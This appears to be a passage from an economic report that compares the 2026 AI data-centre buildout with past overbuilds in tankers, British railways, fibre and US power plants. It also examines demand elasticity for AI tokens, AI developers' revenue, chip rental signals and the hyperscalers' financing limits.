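The closest parallel to a fall in total computing is the decline of the world's tanker fleet. According to United Nations figures, the fleet shrank from about 339 million tons in 1980 to 246 million in 1990, because demand for tanker transport fell after owners had ordered ships expecting it to rise. Computing would fall in a similar way only if customers wanted less AI or developers needed much less hardware to supply it.

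### Signs a forecaster could have used

The most common warning sign was that each step brought a smaller benefit. A faster airliner saved fewer hours than the last one, a larger tanker saved little on construction, and a larger wafer would have saved less than its predecessors. Forecasters could have calculated these savings in advance from public information. The equivalent for computing is how much customers gain from the next tenfold increase, measured in something they pay for rather than in benchmark scores.

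Reluctance to commit money was a good warning for Concorde and for 450-millimetre wafers. Computing shows no such reluctance at the end of 2026, since the hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars of their own. This is only modest reassurance, because orders reflect what buyers expect, and buyers can all be wrong together. Tanker owners were also risking real money in 1973, when they had more tonnage on order than ever before.

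A forecaster can also check whether a trend depends on a temporary condition, which is a sign that it may stop. The tanker boom depended on cheap oil and a closed canal, and Concorde also needed cheap fuel. Forecasters could have listed these conditions beforehand and estimated the effect of losing them, but could not have known when they would end.

The point at which users have enough is usually clear only afterwards. The iPod's capacity quadrupled in the three years after 2004, even though the 40-gigabyte model available that year already held about 10,000 songs, more than most people owned. A forecaster in 2004 could sensibly have argued that the market was satiated.

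## Railways, fibre and power plants built ahead of demand

Capacity can also stop growing while demand is still rising every year, because builders expected demand to rise faster and have already ordered too much. This happened to British railway companies in the 1840s, American electric utilities after 1973 and American telecommunications carriers around 2000.

### How a small error becomes a large surplus

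A power plant or a railway takes years to build, so its owner has to order it for the demand expected at the end of that time. Suppose builders expect demand to multiply by f each year, but it actually multiplies by a. After a construction time of L years:

capacity ÷ demand = (f ÷ a)^L

If utilities expect 7% growth and need ten years to build a plant, they will prepare for demand to rise from 100 units to 197. If growth turns out to be 3%, customers will want only 134, and capacity will be 46% too large. The utilities can then stop ordering and wait for demand to catch up:

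years to absorb the surplus = L × (ln f ÷ ln a − 1)

In this example the wait is about 13 years. The formula assumes that nobody cancels a project and nothing wears out, so its result is close to the worst case.

Suppliers suffer more than builders because their sales depend on the growth of demand rather than its size. A system of 100 units needs seven new units a year to grow 7%, but only three to grow 3%. If growth slows from 7% to 3%, the supplier loses more than half its orders even when there is no surplus capacity, and nearly all of them when there is.

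Competition between builders doesn't correct an error in the forecast if they all rely on it, and can make the error worse. If five companies each build enough for 30% of the market, together they build enough for 150%. Their suppliers see full order books and expand their own factories, although the orders reflect only what the builders expect their customers to want.

### British railways in the 1840s

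Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament, which had to approve each new line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). It approved nearly 9,800 miles in total from 1844 to 1848, and companies had built a little over half of that by 1852.

Investment in British railways rose from £5 million in 1844 to £43.9 million in 1847, when it made up 7.3% of national income and half of all investment in the country. Share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849. Spending kept rising for two years after the peak because investors had agreed to pay for their shares in instalments, and companies kept collecting the money. Later, owners chose to finish lines and earn a small return rather than abandon them and get nothing.

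Railway promoters relied on consultants called traffic takers to estimate demand. In the 1830s the traffic takers usually counted the stage-coach passengers along a proposed route and doubled the number. This crude method worked very well. Six lines that Odlyzko discusses earned 80% of their projected revenue in 1843, and he thinks they were within 5 or 10% of it by 1845. But the lines cost twice as much to build as their engineers had estimated, so they made a profit of 4.5% instead of the promised 10.3%.

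The traffic takers' estimates for hundreds of new lines in the 1840s implied an implausible total revenue for the network of at least £24 million a year by about 1851, four times its revenue in 1845. Odlyzko checks this total with a calculation for the whole country. Passengers travelled about 358 million miles by stage-coach in England and Wales in 1834. Doubling that distance and charging two pence a mile gives £6 million, and goods traffic in its usual proportion adds about £3 million. The gap between £9 million and £24 million is probably due to double counting, because the estimate for each line took little account of competing lines.

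Investors expected to put £200 million to £400 million into railways and hoped for a 10% dividend, which would have required revenue of £30 million to £60 million a year.

The railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, from about 6,900 miles of track. Odlyzko's estimate of £9 million was much too low, mainly because the traffic takers' method ignored economic growth, and goods traffic had more than tripled since 1845. This weakens the argument that investors had enough information by mid-1846 to be certain they would be disappointed. Some economists also dispute that the investors were irrational, and find that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices. Still, someone who had doubled Odlyzko's figure to be safe would have seen that £30 million was out of reach.

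Weak demand only partly explains the poor returns. Promoters had officially projected a profit of about 7%, with running costs taking 40% of revenue, so every £100 of capital had to bring in about £11.70 of revenue a year. Actual revenue was 30 to 40% lower than projected, running costs took half of it, and construction cost 50% more than projected. With a 35% revenue shortfall, the annual profit is £3.80 on £150 of capital, or 2.5%. If only the revenue forecast had been wrong, the return would have been about 4.5%, more than government bonds paid.

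That estimate is close to the actual result. Dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8% from 1849 to 1858, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), while government bonds paid about 3%. In 1855 the Economist praised the railways as engineering but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

The traffic eventually arrived. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848, then passed its 1845 level in 1856. Railway investment had fallen 78% from its peak by 1852, but the network kept growing and reached about 20,000 miles around 1920.

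An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had a better outcome. Share prices collapsed then too, but the lines later paid more than government bonds, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom as both wildly speculative and successful. Many informed people then underestimated what would follow. In September 1843, just before the largest boom, The Economist wrote that most of England's great lines already existed. Both booms were speculative, so excitement was a poor way to tell them apart. The size of the plans was a better sign, since investors in the 1840s wanted to expand the national network tenfold in about six years.

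### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

In the late 1990s many people in American telecommunications believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. That paper cited a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth* that Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, later wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

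Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when it rose roughly a hundredfold, but it approximately doubled each year before and after. The main US networks carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000, so their traffic multiplied by 1.9 to 2.2 each year. In October 1998, well before the crash, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put growth at about 100% a year.

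Builders made a second mistake when they applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing 10%. Four years at those rates would multiply total demand by:

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 4.0

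Demand grew about fourfold by the end of 2001. Meanwhile, carriers increased the length of fibre fivefold, and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, as the builders believed, it would have grown about 2,500-fold over the same period, five times as much as potential capacity did.

The 500-fold figure exaggerates the waste, because carriers could leave fibre dark and put off buying the equipment to light it until they needed the capacity. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* reports an estimate that traffic used 5 to 15% of the capacity of a fully equipped internet backbone. It also notes that the fibre was a small part of the cost. For a company already digging a trench, adding spare strands was a cheap way to prepare for growth.

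Even so, the industry had far more capacity than it could sell. 360networks filed for bankruptcy in 2001, followed in 2002 by Global Crossing and WorldCom, UUNET's parent company. WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud, so the traffic claim doesn't fully explain its failure. New owners bought some of these networks for a small fraction of their original cost. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for a majority stake in Global Crossing, which had gone bankrupt with about $12 billion of debt.

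Traffic kept growing through the crash. If it started at 5 to 15% of capacity and doubled every year, it would fill the network in roughly three to four years. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko also expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years. Cheap surplus capacity probably helped online video spread later in the decade.

### American electricity after 1973

American electricity use grew about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes a 1962 forecast in which the Atomic Energy Commission extended historical growth to 2000 to show that the country would need nuclear power plants. At 7% a year, electricity use would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it roughly doubled.

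Forecasters lowered their expectations only gradually. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, lists the growth that utilities expected over the following ten years:

| Year of forecast | Expected growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0% |
| 1983 | 2.8% |
| 1986 | 2.2% |
| 1989 | 1.9% |

Electricity demand grew about 3% a year in the 1980s, so building for ten years of growth at the 1977 rate would have left utilities with about 30% too much capacity. By the end of the decade their forecasts had become too low, and they raised them slightly.

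*The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that the electric utility industry had lowered its growth forecast every year since 1974. If forecasters made full use of new information, they would be about as likely to raise their next forecast as to lower it. A long run of cuts means they were giving too much weight to the old trend. Analysts have recently raised their forecasts of AI capital spending repeatedly, which suggests that they were also slow to accept a change in growth.

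National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors to a slower economy and to electricity prices, which either stayed high longer or reduced demand more than forecasters expected. Higher prices take years to have their full effect, because much of the energy saving comes when people replace buildings or appliances. A forecaster who looked only at the first year or two after a price rise would have underestimated the response.

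Forecasts of total US energy use in 2000 also failed, for several reasons. The government's last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo assumed that use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, and was nearly twice the actual figure. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson were roughly right about oil and electricity prices in 2000, but their forecast of energy use was more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the error to the models' inability to account for how technology changes in response to prices.

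A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, predicted energy use in 1980 almost exactly, but only by luck, because growth was faster than forecast until 1970 and much slower afterwards. The study's forecast for 2000 was 37% too high, so the accurate 1980 figure was not good evidence that the method worked.

California's energy planners did better by asking what people used electricity for. In the late 1970s nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, so new installations could add little to demand. The planners correctly predicted that growth would slow. They could still have been wrong if people had built much larger houses or decided to keep them cooler.

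Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 of the nuclear reactors they had ordered. In 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished reactors, then the largest municipal bond default in US history. Other reactors cost far more than their owners had expected, so slow demand was not the only reason for the cancellations.

### Who lost, and whether the demand arrived

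The three booms had different results for investors and users.

| Boom | Demand compared with forecast | Investors | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Arrived late | Earned less than government bonds paid | Got a national network |
| US fibre | Arrived late | Lost heavily in several bankruptcies | Got cheap capacity |
| US power plants | Never reached the forecast | Lost money on some cancelled plants | Paid for part of the surplus in their bills |

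If demand arrives later than forecast, new construction falls sharply for a few years and then recovers, but if demand never reaches the forecast, the growth rate has changed permanently.

Investors can lose money even when the technology succeeds, because competition passes most of the benefit to customers. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating US companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. But investors in a boom can also fund the wrong things. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told Harford that Britain's railway boom produced a badly designed network that still causes problems.

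### Are AI data centres another case?

AI investment is still a smaller share of national income than British railway investment was at its peak. The $720 billion to $740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 is about 2.3% of US national income. Railway investment was 2.0% of British national income in 1839, during the boom that paid off, and 7.3% in 1847. America's long-distance fibre networks cost on the order of $100 billion, about 1% of one year's national income.

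The comparison is approximate, since the four companies build partly abroad and some of their spending isn't for AI. If their capex kept growing 70% a year, it would reach the share of income that railway investment took in 1847 in a little over two years. Investing such a large share requires customers' payments to become very large too, though it doesn't prove that the investment is a mistake.

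AI chips lose value much faster than railway track or fibre. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 each year, buying the same computing power new will cost 20 to 35% of the original price after four years. A railway that opened in 1848 could still earn money from traffic that arrived in 1856, but a chip left idle for eight years would be nearly worthless, so its owner would gain little from late demand. Buildings and power connections last longer and are the parts of a data centre most like fibre.

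Demand for AI computing still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, whereas most fibre was unused in 2001. This difference is important, but heavy use of existing equipment is weak evidence that customers will need the equipment on order. British railways were also busy in 1845. Their revenue per mile had risen 13% in two years, while Parliament was approving the lines that would ruin many shareholders. American electricity use also grew quickly until the year the trend broke.

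Shorter construction times make a modest forecasting error less dangerous for AI than it was for utilities. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build and its owners expect demand for computing to grow 2.5 times a year. If demand only doubles each year, capacity will be 56% too large, but demand will catch up in about eight months. If growth drops to 25% a year, capacity will be four times demand and the surplus will last about six years, long enough for the chips to lose most of their value. Companies can limit the damage by finishing the buildings and delaying the chips, much as carriers laid fibre and left it unused.

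Odlyzko told Harford that comparisons between AI and railways are unconvincing, because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. Railway investors still lost money in the 1840s, so the lack of a similar understanding of AI is weak evidence that AI will do worse. The fibre builders' mistake is a more useful comparison. They assumed that the whole network was growing as fast as a tenth of it was, and a forecaster would repeat that mistake by assuming that the world's need for AI chips will grow as fast as OpenAI's computing capacity recently has.

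## Testing whether buyers will pay for more computing

Demand for AI chips can grow because computing gets cheaper, or because AI becomes useful enough that customers want more computing at the same price. Forecasters should estimate the two effects separately, because they can measure the trend in price-performance but can't measure in advance how quickly people will find new uses for AI.

### What cheaper computing does to spending

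Economists describe the response to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, then:

quantity = A × price^(−ε)

Here A is the strength of demand, which grows when customers want more at an unchanged price. Spending is price times quantity, or A × price^(1 − ε). If price-performance improves by a factor of g, the price of a unit of computing falls to 1/g of what it was, which gives:

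growth in spending = growth in A × g^(ε − 1)

At an elasticity of 1, the larger quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so spending doesn't change. Below 1, customers use more computing but spend less on it. The table applies the formula to price-performance that improves by a factor of 1.3 a year. The last column gives the growth in A that would bring total spending growth to 70%, the rate at which hyperscalers' capex has been growing.

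| Elasticity | Yearly spending growth from cheaper computing alone | Yearly growth in A needed for 70% spending growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −12% | 94% |
| 1 | 0% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 49% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 69% | 1% |

Falling prices could therefore sustain the trend by themselves only if the elasticity were about 3. If price-performance improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, an elasticity of about 2.3 would be enough. The elasticity needed is a little higher in both cases, because customers also pay for electricity, buildings and profit margins, which don't get cheaper along with the chips.

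### How buyers of AI respond to price

The best evidence comes from the market where software developers buy access to AI models. They pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied this market in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. Its customers are mostly young companies that make apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, so they are not typical of AI customers as a whole.

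Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity by comparing companies that sell the same model. Comparing different models would give a misleading estimate, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-source model, and some of these models have more than 20 sellers, which charge quite different prices. When one seller changes its price, the model stays the same, so a change in that seller's sales is more likely to be an effect of the price.

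The estimates use 32,539 daily observations, all from OpenRouter. The elasticity was 0.55 without any correction for quality and 1.08 when comparing sellers of the same model. Allowing for lasting differences between sellers and for daily swings in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

The elasticity for the whole market should be much lower. A company that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, which can't happen if every company cuts prices together. Suppose each seller has an elasticity of 1.1 and three-quarters of its extra sales come from rivals. If all of them cut prices by 10%, each gains about 11% from its own cut and loses about 8% to the others' cuts, so total sales rise by only about 3%. OpenRouter's software also favours cheaper sellers when a customer doesn't choose one, so part of the measured response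 may not reflect customers' decisions.

These estimates describe what happens within days or weeks of a price change. Companies take much longer to decide whether to build AI into their work, and Demirer and colleagues think years of falling prices may increase use far more than their estimates imply. They reject the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises the total use of a resource, only in the short run.

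A second estimate depends heavily on an assumption about market size. It comes from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University student paper that used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data. Prices of individual models hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped the models into 20 products by developer and quality tier. The average elasticity was 0.78. Lisk had to assume how large the market was beyond OpenRouter, and took it to be twice the observed use. Assuming 1.5 times instead raised the elasticity to 1.10. Neither study could observe how many new customers lower prices would bring in, which a forecaster needs to know.

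### The price cuts of summer 2026

OpenAI's price cuts in July and August 2026 were much larger than the price changes in either study. Its GPT-5.6 family, released on 9 July, consists of Sol, the most capable model, Terra, a mid-priced one, and Luna, the cheapest. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a 50% discount on Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. With the discount included, customers then paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra than at launch.

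| Model | Price compared with launch | Daily tokens compared with 8–26 July | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.1× | 13.8× | 1.4× | 1.1 |
| Terra | 0.4× | 5.6× | 2.2× | 1.9 |
| Sol (no discount) | 1× | 1.1× | 1.1× | – |

The last two columns are calculated from OpenRouter's figures as if the later, lower prices had applied for the whole period. The implied elasticities are for single products, and about three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other developers. But most of those developers, though not Anthropic, still sold more tokens than before, so the discounts may also have increased total use.

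When the 50% discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet over the next six days customers used 38% more tokens a day than during the discount. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, so a few large accounts must have been rapidly increasing their use. Demand for these new models was evidently growing for reasons besides price, so the elasticities in the table are probably too high.

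More tokens also don't require proportionally more chips. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the lower prices to making the models more efficient to run. If Luna needed 80% less computing per token, its use would have to grow fivefold to keep the same chips busy.

Monthly totals are even easier to misread. Vercel, another company that routes requests to AI models, reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that its customers spent 37% more in July while paying 13.6% less per token. They must have used about 59% more tokens. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be 3.2, slightly more than the trend requires, but the market was already growing quickly. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes its prices.

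Long-run estimates for ordinary computers are much lower than 3. The economist Gregory Chow put the elasticity at roughly 1.4 in a 1967 study of American computers, and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated roughly 1.3 in 1996 from later data. At an elasticity of 1.4, spending would grow about 11% a year if price-performance improved 1.3 times a year. For spending to grow 70%, customers would also have to want 53% more computing every year at an unchanged price, or more than eight times as much after five years.

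### Where new demand comes from

A forecast that computing will continue to grow at its recent rate is therefore mostly a forecast that people will keep finding new uses for AI, as they have so far. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. Customers used the savings to move to better models, so they still paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens through 2025, and they bought many more tokens.

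New models vary in how much demand they create. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor, while Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users without any visible loss to its competitors. In the larger study, total use on OpenRouter rarely jumped above its trend when a major model came out, so steady adoption seems to have mattered more than any single release.

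Better models are also worth more for some tasks than for others. In late 2025, developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. At least nine-tenths of all tokens came from models well below the best available. Existing models are already good enough for many tasks, so growth in demand for the most expensive computing depends on harder ones. The most promising of these are the long tasks that AI agents carry out by themselves, and Anthropic says its agent products use more computing than its other products.

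### AI company revenue at the end of 2026

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than any elasticity could explain. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 11 times as much as a year earlier (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a more recent figure. Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue by scaling 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscription charges up to a full year. It warns that the number is not a forecast and that no outside party has verified the data behind it.

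Third-quarter revenue annualises to $68 billion, so the October run-rate was about 19% higher. The midpoints of the two periods are about two months apart, so the growth rate was about 30% a quarter. That would be a further slowdown, but at that rate revenue would still nearly triple in a year.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue was reportedly $10 billion, almost triple that of a year earlier.

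The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because the companies account differently for sales made through cloud companies, which keep part of the customer's payment. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the developer receives $30. Under gross accounting, the developer records $100 of revenue and a $70 expense. Under net accounting, it records $30 of revenue. Anthropic counts the full payment. The $70 billion run-rate widely reported for OpenAI in September was also calculated this way, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The gap between the companies is therefore probably much smaller than the difference between Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion. Growth rates are safer to compare, as long as each company keeps the same accounting method and mix of sales channels.

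Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, more than five times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year, and its revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's revenue and computing costs have both grown about threefold. Up to September, both companies' revenue kept pace with or outgrew their spending on computing. The first clear exception came in the autumn, when OpenAI's revenue was flat.

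### Telling a supply limit from a demand limit

Growth in computing may slow because suppliers can't deliver more or because customers don't want more. Sales figures look the same in either case. A forecaster can usually tell the two apart by looking at rental prices, use and backlog (the value of signed contracts that a supplier has yet to fulfil) together.

| Sign | If supply is the limit | If demand is the limit |
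|---|---|---|
| Rental price of a given chip | Rises, or falls more slowly than new chips improve | Falls faster than new chips improve |
| Use | Customers rent nearly every working chip | Chips stand idle |
| Backlog | Grows, and customers take delivery | Shrinks, or customers delay and cancel |

Any one of these measures can mislead. An owner can keep chips busy by renting them cheaply, so full use is weak evidence of demand unless the rental price is also known. Even if demand is weak, rental prices can rise because memory has become more expensive, but some chips should then be idle. A backlog reflects only what customers expected when they signed, as tanker owners' orders did in 1973.

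In autumn 2026 all three signs pointed to a supply limit. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had a backlog of $104.2 billion in the second quarter, when Gerut (2026) reported that its near-term capacity was effectively sold out. By the end of the third quarter the backlog was about $132.5 billion, and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company was largely sold out through 2027.

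*CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's managers also told analysts prices had risen about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. The company's older Nvidia chips, Ampere (introduced in 2020) and Hopper (2022), cost 30 to 50% more to rent than in the second quarter. Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so customers must have been short of computing of any kind. These figures come from managers' comments, not a published index.

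CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast for the year without raising its forecast of how much power its data centres would be using. It had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts but only about 1.7 in operation. The extra revenue was coming from higher prices and a different mix of contracts, and some of it will disappear when supply catches up with demand.

Oracle reported similar results. In the quarter it reported in September, customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips, and those whose contracts expired paid 20% more to renew, according to Thoelcke. Its backlog was $664 billion, more than seven times the revenue it expects for the fiscal year. Anthropic, which normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because it needed more computing than it had planned for and had to buy some at a premium, Deutscher reports.

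The amount of computing customers request is less informative than the prices. The television host Jim Cramer said that Intrator had described CoreWeave as ten times oversubscribed for 2027. But customers who expect to be turned away may request the same capacity from several suppliers, so total requests in a shortage can far exceed what customers intend to buy.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer chips

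Signs of a demand limit are easier to find among the businesses that buy AI than among the companies that rent chips. Ramp, which companies use to manage spending, found that American businesses paid $0.68 per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said many companies now steer employees towards cheaper models by default.

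The largest spenders also cut back. Ramp's top 1% of customers, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, spent nearly 10% less per employee in August. That was only one month, in the holiday season, and Anthropic's October run-rate suggests that its customers did not keep cutting. But these companies had been spending about $7,200 per employee per month, or $86,000 a year, which is more than many of their employees would earn elsewhere in the economy. At that level, even enthusiastic customers start to check what they are getting for their money.

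Tokens can get cheaper while chips get more expensive if each token takes less computing to produce and customers buy enough extra tokens to keep the chips busy. This seems to have happened in 2026. If growth in use slowed, AI developers' revenue would weaken first, and chip rental prices would follow as old contracts expired. Developers' revenue would therefore give forecasters an earlier warning than chip prices.

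For that reason, OpenAI's flat run-rate deserves more attention than CoreWeave's full order book. It could mean that demand is reaching a limit. But revenue would also stay roughly flat after large price cuts if the elasticity of demand were 1, because OpenAI would sell more tokens for the same money. OpenAI may also have lost customers to Anthropic, or lacked the chips to serve more. Two months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but several more flat months, along with falling rental prices, would be strong evidence of a slowdown.

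### Who finally pays

Adding up revenue across the AI industry can count the same money more than once. A law firm might pay Anthropic $100. Anthropic then pays $60 of that to Amazon for computing, and Amazon pays $30 of the $60 to a chipmaker. The three suppliers report a total of $190 in revenue, but only $100 came from a customer outside the industry. Demand for chips lasts only as long as outside customers, or investors who expect such customers to appear, keep paying.

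In the year to September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000, according to EconoTimes. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. These counts don't show how much the very largest customers pay, which Ramp's data suggest is a great deal.

The demand that computing suppliers face is much more concentrated. Anthropic has agreements worth more than $100 billion each with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX, and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle. If Oracle's $664 billion backlog includes its agreements with both developers in full, they account for at least 60% of it. Large backlogs at several suppliers are therefore not independent evidence of demand, because they rest largely on the same two developers' expectations.

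Some purchases use the supplier's money. Demirer and colleagues note that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud as its main partner for training. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) attributed much of the multibillion-dollar business in Amazon's Trainium chips to Anthropic's commitment to use 500,000 of them. Orders that a supplier has funded show its confidence in the customer, but they are weak evidence of demand for the final product. This matters less in Anthropic's case than it once did, because Anthropic's customers paid it more than twice Amazon's $8 billion in the third quarter alone.

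CoreWeave still depends on its customers and suppliers for capital. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects most of its capital in 2027 to come from customers' advance payments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, whose chips it buys. Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more within three months. An advance payment is better evidence of demand than an order because the customer has already paid, but it is weaker evidence if the customer is an AI developer spending its investors' money.

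Hyperscalers also use a lot of computing themselves. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who use its AI shopping assistant are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. People who already intend to buy are probably more likely to use the assistant, so the figure overstates its effect. Internal uses may well be profitable, but outsiders have no price to check this against.

Research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, are another large source of demand with no immediate customer. Developers buy this computing because they expect better models to earn money later and fear falling behind their rivals. They could cut it quickly if revenue disappointed, or redirect it to serving users. If OpenAI redirected half of this computing, it could handle about 50% more use without buying more chips.

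### Whether AI makes customers more productive

In the long run, businesses will pay for AI only if it makes them more productive. So far, national statistics show little sign of this. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Those gains come from construction and shareholders' spending, so they would appear even if the data centres proved useless. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

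Experiments on individual workers have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer-support staff resolved about 15% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor guides to what customers gain today.

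The lack of a visible productivity boom is also weak evidence against present demand. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue of about $108 billion a year. That equals a third of 1% of US national income, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if AI were worth twice what customers paid, the gain would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

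If recent growth continues, spending on AI chips will reach $2.6 trillion in 2030, equal to about 8% of current US national income or 2% of the world's. To justify that spending, customers would have to gain at least that much each year, even before counting the cost of buildings and power. Gains that large would be hard to miss in economic statistics, so a forecaster who expects the trend to continue should also expect productivity growth to pick up noticeably by about 2028. If it hasn't by then, investors will be funding a growing share of the chips in anticipation of customers who have not yet appeared.

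## Testing how long the spending can be financed

Even if customers eventually pay for all the computing that companies are building, the companies have to buy the chips first. Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for them out of their own earnings. In 2026 they began to spend more than their businesses brought in, so the growth of computing now depends partly on lenders and shareholders.

### Operating cash flow

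Operating cash flow is the money a company's ordinary business brings in before any investment. Subtracting capex from it gives free cash flow, which can go to shareholders or repay debt. Capex reduces free cash flow immediately but reduces profit only gradually, because accountants spread an asset's cost over its useful life as depreciation. A company can therefore report record profits while running short of cash.

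In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' capex with their operating cash flow, using the companies' regulatory filings. Over the same 12 quarters in which capex grew about 70% a year, operating cash flow grew about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The same calculation works for a single company:

years until capex catches up = ln(cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(capex growth factor ÷ cash flow growth factor)

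At those growth rates, a company whose cash flow is twice its capex has about 2.1 years left.

The crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on when the cash-flow curve starts, and adjusting for seasonal patterns, such as Amazon's holiday sales, delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI counted only cash payments, so it left out new finance leases, under which a company gets equipment now and pays for it over several years. It also did not estimate how much extra cash the new data centres would eventually bring in.

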